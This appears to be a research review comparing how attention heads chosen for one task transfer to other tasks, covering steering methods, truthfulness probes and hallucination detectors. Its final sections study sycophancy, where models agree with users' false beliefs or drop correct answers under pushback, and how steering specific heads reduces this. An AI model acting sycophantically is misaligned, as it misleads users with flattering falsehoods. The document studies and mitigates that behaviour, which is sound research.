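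This is reasonable evidence that the vector learned at a head can be task-specific. It also fits with the finding that the choice of heads makes little difference on CLUTRR. A fixed vector is the same for every story, so it can't indicate whether a character is an uncle or a cousin, but it can make the model more likely to answer with a family word. Vectors at many different heads could probably do this.

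However, the evidence is limited to a few examples, and some of the top tokens are meaningless fragments. Each published example comes from a different head, so none shows the same head with family words among its top tokens after training on CLUTRR and qualifying words after training on TruthfulQA. That comparison would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the head.

### Swapping heads while keeping the vectors fixed

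If retraining hides differences between heads, a swap without retraining should reveal them. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, ran one on Llama-3.1-8B. They first showed the model prompts with ten worked examples of a task and averaged each head's output at the last token. This gave one fixed vector t for every head. They then trained a single number α between 0 and 1 per head, which controls how far t replaces the head's own output o when the prompt contains no examples:

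o ← (1 − α) · o + α · t

Most of the trained values ended up close to 0 or 1, and about half of the 1,024 heads had values above 0.5. For the swap, Park and colleagues kept the vectors and test questions of one task but replaced the outputs of the heads selected for another task, across 57 short tasks.

Some closely related tasks could use each other's heads with little or no loss. English-to-French translation scored 81.2% with its own heads and 80.7% with those selected for English-to-German. English-to-German scored 68.2% with its own heads and 71.4% with the French ones. But the score for picking the one adjective from a list of five words fell from 94.3% with its own heads to 3.3% with those selected for picking a verb from a list of three. The score for picking the alphabetically first word fell from 84.8% to 5.7% with the heads selected for picking the last.

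These losses are far larger than LoFiT's 10 points, probably because the vectors are fixed and can't adapt to the new location, and because the intervention overwrites about 500 heads. Replacing the outputs of heads that a task had rejected lowered average accuracy on the 57 tasks from 9.9% to 3.7%. A borrowed set may therefore fail both by missing useful heads and by damaging heads that the task needs to leave alone. Sharing many heads with the task's own set would not prevent this, since even two random sets of this size have about half their heads in common.

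### Newer methods that rescale or retrain heads

Scaling a head's output also ties an intervention closely to what the head computes. In *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train only one number per head, β, and multiply the head's output by 1 + β, which gives 512 trained numbers for Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the β values after training on 100 examples from each of four text-classification tasks: sorting film reviews by sentiment, news articles by topic, tweets by emotion, and web addresses by whether they are phishing links.

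Heads 3 and 14 in layer 15 received large positive values on all four datasets. Most other heads with large changes had them on only one dataset. Head 11 in layer 14, for example, had a large change only on the phishing dataset. There it attended only to the word "Phishing" among the labels of the worked examples, while its attention on the other datasets showed no clear pattern.

Oikarinen and colleagues then adjusted the two shared heads without any training. Switching both off lowered average accuracy over the four tasks from 70.7% to 66.8%, and doubling their contribution raised it to 71.7%. So a small part of what one task learns can help others directly. But they didn't compare these heads with other pairs, and they tested them on the same four datasets used to select them. Training on phishing also slightly improved accuracy on the other three datasets, whereas most competing methods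 lowered it.

Lai and colleagues dispute LoFiT's way of choosing heads more than its conclusion about tasks. They object that LoFiT selects heads by how useful it is to scale them, but then trains only offsets. Their method, JoLA, learns the selection and the edit together:

z ← (1 + g_m · m) ⊙ z + g_a · a

The gates g_m and g_a are numbers between 0 and 1 that switch the scaling m and the offset a on or off for each head. A penalty on the expected number of open gates closes most of them during training.

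With 200 training examples per task, JoLA reached 47.0% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult ten-option questions, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. LoFiT reached 27.8%, below the model's 40.0% without training. On commonsense questions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores were 82.4% for JoLA, 69.9% for LoFiT and 78.7% without training.

These results suggest that LoFiT does not carry over reliably to newer models, but the comparison is probably unfair to it. Lai and colleagues averaged LoFiT's results over five settings instead of tuning it for each task. They used learning rates of 0.0005 and 0.005, where Yin and colleagues had used 0.005 to 0.02 for the offset vectors. JoLA did worse without its gates, so restricting which heads change still helps on these models. Lai and colleagues did not train one task on the heads selected for another, so LoFiT's main claim about task-specific heads remains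 untested on these models.

The choice of heads also matters when training changes the weights inside them. Shi and colleagues ranked heads by the size of their gradient and used reinforcement learning to train only the top half, the bottom half or a random half. Training raised Qwen3-4B's mathematics score from 42.4% to 56.9% with the top half, 53.3% with a random half and 50.8% with the bottom half. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the random half scored higher on mathematics, at 38.6% against 36.7%. The random-half runs were not repeated, so small differences involving them mean little.

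Results from models that process images are similarly mixed. *Efficient Few-Shot Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that training two random heads per layer generalises less well than training two selected ones. In a robot-control model, *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) finds that 20 random heads reach 82.5% accuracy in a classification check, which the paper calls surprisingly competitive. The selected sets for different robot tasks overlap by 5% to 74%. The paper takes this as a sign of task-specific heads, but an overlap as high as 74% is hard to reconcile with that interpretation.

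Shi and colleagues also ran something close to a head-swap test by training tasks one after another. Their head rankings for mathematics, coding and instruction-following differed more between tasks than between samples of the same task, but were still similar overall, so two tasks would often select many of the same heads. In one arrangement, they assigned the first task its top-ranked heads and limited the second to the heads that were left. The model still learned the second task, only slightly less well than when they assigned heads to the two tasks alternately. When they then reset the first task's heads to their original weights, the model lost most of what it had learned on the first task but kept its performance on the second.

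## Can one set of heads be selected to serve many tasks?

LoFiT's results favour selecting heads separately for each task, but Zhang and colleagues had designed PASTA the year before on the assumption that some heads are worth steering whatever the task. To find them, PASTA profiles heads on several tasks and keeps those that do well on all of them. Steering these heads improved two models even on tasks left out of the profiling, though usually by less than when the task was included. It is less clear how much the tasks have in common, because in one of the two models their lists of heads are little more alike than random lists would be.

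### How PASTA profiles a model

PASTA steers attention heads by shifting their attention towards a passage the user has marked. It uses no trained vectors, so adapting it to a model mostly means choosing which heads to steer. This choice matters a great deal. On one of the tasks below, steering all 1,024 heads of LLaMA-7B gave worse results than no steering.

The profiling uses four tasks. In JSON formatting, the model reads a short biography and gives the person's occupation in JSON. In pronoun changing, it rewrites a biography, replacing "he" and "she" with "they". In both tasks, the marked passage is the instruction. In BiasBios, the model picks the person's occupation from 28 options, and the marked passage is the biography's first sentence, which normally states the occupation. In CounterFact, the prompt gives an old fact and a new one that replaces it, and the marked passage is the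 new fact.

For each task, PASTA ranks the heads by the model's score on 1,000 training examples with one head steered at a time. If R_i is the ranking for task i, the final set T contains the heads that are in the top k for every task:

T = R_1[1:k] ∩ R_2[1:k] ∩ R_3[1:k] ∩ R_4[1:k]

For LLaMA-7B, that comes to about 4.1 million runs of the model. Fewer runs can be enough, since profiling the JSON task on 200 examples led to 95.0% valid JSON, compared with 95.6% for 1,000 examples.

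Testing heads one at a time can't show how they behave together. Zhang and colleagues found that steering more heads made LLaMA-7B follow formatting instructions more closely, but steering too many made the content of its answers worse. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

### Task-specific, union and intersection sets

Zhang and colleagues compared the intersection with two alternatives. A task-specific set contains the best heads for the task being tested, and a union set combines the best heads for all four tasks. These are the average scores over the four tasks, in percent:

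| Model | No steering | Task-specific | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 67.29 | 96.57 | 92.22 | 95.46 |
| GPT-J | 44.96 | 93.29 | 88.21 | 85.22 |

On LLaMA-7B, the intersection scores only about one point lower than task-specific heads. The union does worse even though it includes each task's best heads, so the additional heads must do some harm, either because they suit only other tasks or because there are too many of them.

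On GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, the intersection scored eight points below the task-specific sets. Almost seven of those points came from the JSON formatting task. With the intersection, 91.5% of GPT-J's answers were valid JSON but only 18.6% gave the right occupation, fewer than the 25.1% without steering. With task-specific heads, the figures were 85.7% and 79.4%. The intersection probably drew too much attention to the instruction and too little to the biography, which contains the answer. On the other three tasks, the intersection averaged 95.3%, slightly better than the union and less than two points below task-specific heads.

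This comparison favors shared heads more than LoFiT's head-swap test did. Every head in the intersection is, by construction, in the top k for the task being tested, so no task has to rely on heads selected only for other tasks.

### Leaving a task out

A stricter test is to profile only three tasks and evaluate the model on the fourth. Zhang and colleagues did this for each task in turn. Few-shot prompting, which puts three worked examples in the prompt, was the strongest method without steering:

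| Model | No steering | Few-shot prompting | PASTA, task left out | PASTA, task included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 67.29 | 73.45 | 85.89 | 95.46 |
| GPT-J | 44.96 | 59.65 | 77.80 | 85.22 |

Heads selected on other tasks gave about two thirds of the full improvement on LLaMA-7B and four fifths on GPT-J, but the results varied a lot between tasks. Leaving CounterFact out of head selection made almost no difference to either model's results on it. Transfer was weak on JSON formatting. LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON 88.2% of the time, up from 60.0% without steering, but gave the right occupation only 49.1% of the time, down from 54.9%. GPT-J scored 46.7% and 34.7% on the same two measures, far below the 84.2% and 72.7% it reached with few-shot prompting.

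GPT-J's result on pronouns is also doubtful. It scored 91.6% with the task left out, but the score depends only on whether the pronouns have changed. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* that an empty answer would get full marks. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by discarding results with a fluency score below 3.0 (low scores indicate repetitive or broken text). This result had a fluency of exactly 3.00, compared with 5.91 without steering, so some of the 91.6% may come from poor text that contains no "he" or "she".

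Zhang and colleagues chose the number of heads separately for each task by cross-validation, so the left-out task's labelled data may still have influenced how many heads they steered. They also do not report a comparison with the same number of random heads. Random heads produced most of LoFiT's improvement, so without this comparison it is hard to know how much of PASTA's transfer depends on the profiling.

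### How many heads do the four tasks share?

For LLaMA-7B, top-k lists of 300, 400 and 500 heads gave intersections of 25, 53 and 86. Zhang and colleagues do not compare these sizes with chance, but the calculation is short. If the four lists were independent, a given head would be on any one of them with probability k/N and on all four with probability (k/N)⁴. The expected size of the intersection is therefore

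N · (k/N)⁴ = k⁴ / N³

With N = 1,024 and k = 400, that is 24 heads. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16 heads, so N is 448.

| Model | k | Heads on all four lists | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 300 | 25 | 8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 400 | 53 | 24 |
| LLaMA-7B | 500 | 86 | 58 |
| GPT-J | 250 | 52 | 43 |
| GPT-J | 275 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-J | 300 | 111 | 90 |
| GPT-J | 350 | 153 | 167 |

The comparison holds only if the sizes refer to all four tasks, which they almost certainly do. Zhang and colleagues give the sizes right after describing how they profiled the four tasks, and they report the same size, 86, for three different evaluation tasks on LLaMA-7B. Leaving out a different task each time would be unlikely to give identical sizes. If the sizes did refer to only three tasks, independent lists would share 26, 61 and 119 heads by chance, and LLaMA-7B's tasks would show no agreement beyond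 chance.

LLaMA-7B's four lists share more heads than chance would predict. Their intersections are 17 to 29 heads larger than expected for random lists, for which the standard deviation is between 3 and 6 heads. Still, only 8% of each task's top 300 heads, and 17% of its top 500, are on all four lists. GPT-J's intersections range from 14 heads below the expected size to 21 above it, and the standard deviation for random lists is 5 or 6 heads. Its lists cover more than half of the model, so a large intersection is weak evidence that the tasks need the same heads.

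Even LLaMA-7B's excess overlap might arise mainly because the same heads work badly for all four tasks, rather than because the same heads are useful for all of them. Suppose performance on every task was poor when PASTA steered heads in the same eight of the 32 layers, and did not depend on which of the other heads it steered. Four random top-400 lists drawn from the remaining 768 heads would share about 57 heads, slightly more than the 53 observed.

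The size of the intersection is also a poor predictor of transfer. GPT-J kept a larger share of its improvement on left-out tasks than LLaMA-7B did, even though its lists agreed much less. Zhang and colleagues have published separate multi-task, task-agnostic and task-specific lists for both models, so it would be easy to compare the task-specific lists pair by pair and layer by layer.

### Why might attention steering transfer better than trained offsets?

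PASTA's intersection of heads scored within about a point of task-specific heads on LLaMA-7B, whereas in LoFiT, training on another task's heads could lower the score by ten points. The most likely reason is that PASTA does the same thing in every task, which is to increase attention to a passage the user has marked as important. A head that carries information from whatever it attends to could be useful whether that passage contains an instruction, an occupation or a new fact. LoFiT's vectors have to supply something specific to the task, such as making family words or cautious words more likely, and the best heads for that may differ between tasks.

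PASTA's tasks are also unusually alike. Three of the four use the same collection of biographies, and two of those three mark an instruction at the end of the prompt. When pronoun changing is the left-out task, profiling still includes the JSON task, which also has biographies followed by a marked instruction. CounterFact is the only task with different source material, and it transferred best, which is evidence against the shared biographies fully explaining the transfer. But CounterFact may also be the easiest task for PASTA, since the model only has to prefer one of two facts and the user has marked the right one.

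The overlap figures don't show that PASTA's tasks have more heads in common than LoFiT's, because LoFiT compares pairs of lists containing about 3% of the heads, while PASTA intersects four lists containing 29% to 78% of them. The methods do differ in how much performance they lose when they use heads not chosen for the task.

### AutoPASTA: borrowing heads between question-answering datasets

*Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for a user to mark the passage. Its method, AutoPASTA, first prompts the model to name the sentence that supports the answer to a question. A small text-matching model then finds the closest sentence in the original passage, and AutoPASTA steers attention to that sentence while the model answers.

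AutoPASTA also shortens the search for heads. It first steers one whole layer at a time, keeps the best few layers, and tests individual heads only in those. Keeping six of 32 layers takes 32 + 6 × 32 = 224 evaluations instead of 1,024. On one dataset, steering the heads it found in Vicuna-7B produced exactly right answers 15.4% of the time, compared with 14.8% for heads from the full search. So the full search does not reliably find the best set, even for the task it is run on.

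The transfer test used two datasets, Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different passages. Zhang and colleagues selected heads on each dataset and tested them on both. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Model | Tested on | No steering | Heads from the same dataset | Heads from the other dataset |
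|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Natural Questions | 5.9 | 15.4 | 11.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | HotpotQA | 18.1 | 29.5 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions | 31.6 | 33.5 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | HotpotQA | 42.6 | 58.1 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Natural Questions | 30.0 | 40.5 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | HotpotQA | 42.6 | 50.9 | 58.3 |

Steering with heads selected on the other dataset beat no steering in all six cases. Vicuna-7B did better on each dataset with the heads selected on that dataset. In Llama 3 8B, the heads selected on HotpotQA were better on both datasets, while in Llama 3 70B, the heads selected on Natural Questions were better on both. In the Llama 3 models, a set's general quality seems to have mattered more than whether it matched the dataset.

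That is good evidence that closely related tasks can use the same heads, but it also suggests that the selection is noisy. If a set from another dataset beats a task's own set by seven or eight points, the search on that task missed a much better set. The Llama 3 results also need repeating, because the two models' steered scores are almost the same once you switch the labels "same dataset" and "other dataset", which is strange for models of such different sizes.

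### PASTA on newer models

Li and colleagues tested PASTA on five models from 2025 while developing a competing method, SEKA. SEKA changes the keys, the vectors that a head compares with the current token to decide where to attend. It chooses heads by measuring how far the keys for a piece of text move when a relevant question replaces an irrelevant one in the prompt. This selection takes one or two minutes, compared with about two hours for PASTA's search.

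They ran PASTA with heads from its own search and with heads selected by SEKA's measure. In these models several attention heads share the same keys, so they tried two ways of translating SEKA's selection into a list of attention heads. The table gives scores in percent for two of the models, using a stricter pronoun measure that also requires the model to keep the rest of the text:

| Model | Task | No steering | PASTA's own search | SEKA heads, direct | SEKA heads, transformed |
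|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | CounterFact | 45.0 | 97.2 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | BiasBios | 79.8 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Pronouns | 93.1 | 47.2 | 55.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | CounterFact | 39.0 | 92.7 | 82.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | BiasBios | 76.1 | 81.0 | 86.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pronouns | 98.0 | 82.3 | 62.9 | 98.9 |

Each way of choosing heads in this table does poorly on at least one task. In both models, each is best on exactly one task. On pronouns, two of the three sets made Qwen3-4B perform far worse than it did without steering. The pattern differs in other models. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, all three sets reduced the pronoun score from 93.9% to below 70%.

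SEKA's own results are more encouraging for shared heads. Its measure comes from one set of artificial examples, so each model has a single ranking of heads that is used for all tasks. Only the cut-off changes, so a smaller set of heads is always contained in a larger one. With its own form of steering, SEKA raised Qwen3-8B to 99.1% on CounterFact and 88.7% on BiasBios, and left its pronoun score almost unchanged at 98.6%. But Li and colleagues tuned the cut-off and the steering strength for each task. On Qwen3-8B, they used a stricter cut-off and much weaker steering for pronouns than for the other two tasks. One ranking can apparently serve all three tasks if the cut-off and steering strength vary.

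Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, dropped the JSON task because current models almost always get it right, and used harder tests of instruction-following instead. They went back to task-specific sets of heads, steering 50 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each benchmark. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers meet requirements such as a word limit, PASTA at its usual strength lowered the share of prompts with every requirement met from 73.5% to 66.7%. A weaker setting, which multiplies the other attention weights by 0.1 instead of 0.01, raised the share to 76.5%.

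Kang and Kim's other results show the same problem GPT-J had with JSON. When the model had to solve school mathematics problems and answer in JSON, the weaker setting raised correct formatting from 79.2% to 98.9% but reduced correct answers from 82.7% to 62.7%, even though the heads were chosen for that task. The selection may have been poor, however, because they profiled each benchmark on only 10 or 11 examples. If each example is scored as right or wrong, ten examples allow only 11 different scores for 1,024 heads, so many heads will tie.

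*V-Steer*, the method in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, selects heads separately for each prompt. It handles prompts in which a user's instruction conflicts with one from the system's operator. In one pass over the prompt, it calculates how much each instruction contributes, through each head, to the score of the predicted next token. It then selects the heads where the user's instruction contributes more, strengthens the operator's instruction in those heads and weakens the user's. On one set of such conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the operator in 83.5% of answers, up from 6.8% without the method. When selection takes only one pass, a developer has little to gain from reusing a list of heads across tasks.

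## Do heads selected for truthfulness carry over to other datasets and related behaviours?

Using heads selected for truthfulness on one dataset can slightly improve a model's scores on others, but the same method lowered scores on a later model. Many heads carry similar information about whether an answer is correct, so selection on two datasets can produce different heads even when either set would work. Findings on sycophancy conflict. One 2026 study found that sycophancy shares about two thirds of its top heads with judging whether statements are true, while another found an overlap of about a third with truthfulness. The two studies also defined sycophancy differently.

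### From TruthfulQA to other question-answering datasets

Li and colleagues' 2023 method, inference-time intervention, ranks heads by probe accuracy. They trained the probes on 5,918 question-answer pairs, made by combining TruthfulQA's 817 questions with their true and false answers. The probes for many heads did no better than guessing. In their best setting for LLaMA-7B, they shifted the outputs of the top 48 heads.

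The transfer test used the same vectors and settings as TruthfulQA and changed only the dataset. Natural Questions and TriviaQA provide only true answers, so GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer to each question. The score on these two datasets was how often the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

Yin and colleagues later used the same versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA to test Llama 2-7B-Chat after adapting it to TruthfulQA. They compared inference-time intervention with LoFiT, here applied to about a tenth of the heads, and with LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weight matrices and does not select heads. These are the scores in percent:

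| Model | Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 46.6 | 89.6 | 35.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | Inference-time intervention | 51.3 | 91.1 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | None | 62.9 | 76.5 | 40.3 |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | Inference-time intervention | 60.6 | 72.7 | 37.3 |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | LoFiT | 64.4 | 76.7 | 40.5 |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | LoRA | 62.0 | 73.5 | 41.0 |

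Inference-time intervention improved LLaMA-7B on all three datasets. Guessing between two candidate answers would score 50% on Natural Questions, so the model moved from slightly below chance to slightly above it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model improved more on MMLU than on TriviaQA because MMLU's questions resemble TruthfulQA's. If so, some of the MMLU gain may come from the model handling this kind of question better rather than from greater truthfulness.

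On TruthfulQA, shifting the heads in random directions had almost no effect. The experiments on the other datasets included neither this check nor a test of different heads. They also reused the heads and vectors together, so they can't show which of the two transferred.

The gains outside TruthfulQA did not recur on Llama 2-7B-Chat. Inference-time intervention raised the model's TruthfulQA score from 33.7% to 40.0% but lowered the other three scores by 2.3 to 3.8 points. LoFiT raised the TruthfulQA score to 54.5% and left the other scores the same or slightly better.

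Yin and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that LoFiT preserves what the model could already do, but it doesn't show that the truthfulness heads help answer TriviaQA questions. A vector can leave a score unchanged because it has little effect on which of two answers the model prefers. For example, some of LoFiT's TruthfulQA vectors promote qualifying words such as "rarely", which are unlikely to matter when both answers are names. LoRA, which doesn't select heads, also kept the MMLU score at about its original level. To show that the heads matter for TriviaQA, a researcher would have to show that removing them lowers the score more than removing random heads does, or that selecting heads on TriviaQA finds the same ones.

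### Selecting truthfulness heads on many datasets

TruthfulQA covers only a small part of what truthfulness could mean. Its questions test world knowledge and come with no supporting text, as Choi and colleagues note when they compare their method with inference-time intervention on it. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a probe trained on TruthfulQA detects correct answers on other datasets. The probe, which used selected heads of Llama 2-7B-Chat, was right 82.3% of the time on TruthfulQA but only 54.4% on average over eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model directly whether the answers were correct gave 63.3%.

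This makes it doubtful that the transfer on LLaMA-7B came from a general signal for truth, although Liu and colleagues tested a different model.

They then selected heads using 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task. For each of the 1,024 heads, they trained a probe on all the datasets together and measured its accuracy on each one separately. They took the best one or two heads for each dataset and trained a final probe on the combined outputs of all the selected heads. On eight datasets from three kinds of task left out of training, the final probe's accuracy was about 70%, compared with 65% from asking the model. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the amount of data.

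The result supports a shared rule for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but not a shared set of heads. The final probe can use up to 82 heads, combined from those selected on each dataset. The method would work just as well whether the same head was selected on every dataset or 41 different ones were. Liu and colleagues leave interventions to future work, so their study does not show whether these heads affect the model's answers.

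More recent work compares the selections themselves. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how concentrated each head's attention is while the model answers:

D = log T − H

T is the number of tokens the head can attend to, and H is the entropy of its attention weights, so D is zero when the head spreads its attention evenly. A probe used each head's D to predict whether the answer was correct. An L1 penalty set the probe's weights for most heads to zero, and the remaining heads were selected. A few heads were selected on more than one of TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), but none were selected on all four.

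The L1 penalty may account for much of this apparent evidence for dataset-specific heads. When several heads carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and small differences in the data can change which one it keeps. Van Dijk also removed the 50 most heavily weighted heads in Llama-3.2-3B. On TriviaQA, the remaining heads were enough to maintain the probe's performance. The chance that it scored a random correct answer above a random incorrect one went from 0.858 to 0.872.

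*HalluTracer* (2026) finds similar redundancy with probes on the heads' outputs. Its method reads one head in each layer and averages over the layers. In nine combinations of model and dataset, choosing that head at random instead of choosing the best one changed the detection score by at most 0.7 percentage points. The heads selected on two datasets could therefore be entirely different even if detection relies on the same information in both.

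Other detection studies report mixed results on whether the top heads recur across datasets. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) identifies heads in Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B that its method selected in at least 20% of runs across all datasets. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), a probe on the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B detected unsupported claims on different news datasets, but the heads contributing most to the probe's score did not overlap between datasets. The MLP layers contributed in the same pattern each time. The datasets seem to share a direction but not heads, though the heads' contributions fluctuated around zero, so their ranking may be mostly noise.

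### A shared circuit for sycophancy and lying?

In an April 2026 study, Pandey argues that when a sycophantic model agrees with a user's false belief, it has detected the error internally and agrees anyway, rather than failing to detect it. Pandey bases this on the finding that the heads that respond to false statements also respond when a user holds a false belief.

In the sycophancy prompts, the user states an answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the "lying" prompts, the model has to say whether a statement is true or false. Pandey uses "lying" for an internal signal that separates true statements from false ones, so the model does not have to lie in this task. Each task has 200 pairs of prompts, with a wrong answer in one prompt and a right answer in the other, and the two tasks use different questions.

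The score for a head is the size of the difference between what it writes to the residual stream in the two cases:

w(l,i) = ‖W_O(i) · (z̄⁺(l,i) − z̄⁻(l,i))‖

Here z̄⁺ is the head's average output at the last token of the prompt for wrong answers, and z̄⁻ is the same average for right answers. The score ignores the direction of the difference between them, so a head can rank highly on two tasks even if its differences on those tasks point in unrelated directions.

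Pandey therefore sets four criteria for a shared circuit. A head must be in the top K for both tasks, write in similar directions in both, and have an effect when tested by patching. The fourth criterion is relevance to the model's behaviour, which Pandey assesses separately because large models can often manage without these heads. The overlap counts below use only the first criterion. They also include a third task on seven models, in which the prompt instructs the model to lie:

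| Model | K | Shared by sycophancy and true/false judgement | Shared by sycophancy and instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19 | 11 (58%) | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 (87%) | 6 (40%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 (75%) | 11 (34%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 21 (66%) | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 (74%) | 25 (74%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 (62%) | 7 (27%) |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 40 | 16 (40%) | 10 (25%) |
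| Gemma-2-27B | 39 | 26 (67%) | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51 | 30 (59%) | – |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 (72%) | 20 (62%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72 | 57 (79%) | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 (71%) | 26 (36%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 48 (67%) | – |

About one head per row would be shared by chance. The overlap between sycophancy and true/false judgement is close to the overlap between two datasets for the same behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B, 61 of 72 sycophancy heads are the same whether selected on TriviaQA or Natural Questions, and sycophancy shares 51 of 72 with true/false judgement. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding overlaps are 15 of 15 and 13 of 15.

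Part of the overlap is not specific to truth, though, because sentiment and topic tasks still overlap at 4 to 7 times chance. Instructed lying overlaps with sycophancy at 5.5 times chance in Gemma-2-2B and 7 times in Gemma-2-9B. Both figures are within the range for unrelated tasks, so they are weak evidence of anything particular to lying.

Pandey also describes a case where the score is misleading. In Gemma-3-27B, which is not in the main comparison, the two rankings shared 8 of their top 15 heads, but the directions of these heads were almost unrelated. Heads in the first layer dominated both rankings because their outputs were about 100 times larger than those of heads elsewhere.

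### Directions and patching

In six models, Pandey compared each of the top 20 heads' output in the sycophancy task with its output in the true/false task, using cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones). The average was 0.81 in Gemma-2-2B and between 0.43 and 0.56 in the other five models. In each of those five, at least one of the 20 heads had a negative value, so a shared head does not always do the same thing in both tasks.

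Pandey also selected heads for agreement on opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, where neither answer is false. In Llama-3.1-70B, 24 heads ranked in the top 72 for opinion agreement, sycophancy and true/false judgement alike. But the direction for opinion agreement was nearly orthogonal to the one for factual errors, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14 in every model tested.

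Activation patching tests whether the heads affect the model's reply. Pandey ran the model on a prompt with a wrong answer, replaced one head's output with its output on the matching prompt with the right answer, and measured how far the reply shifted. Ranking heads by this effect gave 10 shared heads in the top 15 for Gemma-2-2B and 11 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Three is more than the 0.2 expected by chance, but far below the two thirds that the write-based score gave for the same model. At least in Llama, the large overlap depends on how the heads are scored.

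Path patching works in a similar way but changes one connection at a time, either between two heads or from a head directly to the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections had a correlation of 0.993 between the two tasks. In Phi-4, correlations between the three tasks ranged from 0.988 to 0.995. This is the best evidence that the tasks share connections as well as heads, although a few very strong connections could produce much of the correlation. In Phi-4, patching from the shared heads restored 90% to 102% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, while patching from other heads restored almost none.

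When Pandey set the 13 shared heads of Gemma-2-2B to zero, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements stayed about the same (69% before, 70% after). Pandey concludes that the heads control deference to the user rather than factual knowledge. The heads were selected partly for their response to true and false statements, but the model could judge statements without them, so they are active in both tasks but apparently necessary only for limiting sycophancy.

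In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the 57 shared heads with their average outputs changed sycophancy by 3.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. Patching in their outputs from the right-answer prompts recovered 13% of the difference between the two conditions, compared with 0.7% for random heads. Pandey attributes the weak effect of removing the heads to redundancy, and finds larger effects at this size by removing the sycophancy direction from the whole residual stream, but this does not test these particular heads.

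### Probing heads for sycophancy

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied how a model responds when it answers a TruthfulQA question correctly and the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The model either keeps its answer or switches to a wrong one. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) had used similar challenges and selected 64 heads by path patching. Genadi and colleagues instead trained a probe on each head to distinguish kept answers from switched ones, then steered the heads with the most accurate probes.

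Steering reduced the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma-3-4B and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. Random vectors gave 45.1% and 42.7%. The same setup carried over in part to other datasets:

| Model | Dataset | No steering | Random vectors | Sycophancy vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | MMLU | 52.0 | 53.8 | 44.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | ARC | 52.4 | 52.6 | 51.5 |
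| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 63.9 | 61.9 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ARC | 53.4 | 51.8 | 46.7 |

The steering helped in all four cases, but by only about one point for Gemma on ARC, a set of school science questions. For Llama on MMLU, an instruction to stay truthful scored 58.3%, the same as the steering.

Genadi and colleagues compared these probes with truthfulness probes of the kind used in inference-time intervention. About 32% of the top 32 heads were the same, and the two probes on the same head had an average cosine similarity of −0.22. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction made both its first and second answers more accurate but did not change how often it gave in to pressure. They conclude that truthfulness and resistance to pressure are related but largely separate.

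Their heads overlap little, but probably more than they would by chance. Gemma-3-4B has 272 heads, so if the 32% refers to that model, two random sets of 32 would share about four heads. They would share ten or more only about once in 750 draws.

### Do the two studies disagree?

Pandey's study and the one by Genadi and colleagues each measured both heads and directions, and Pandey found more in common on both measures. This makes the two results harder to reconcile than if Pandey had measured only heads and Genadi and colleagues only directions.

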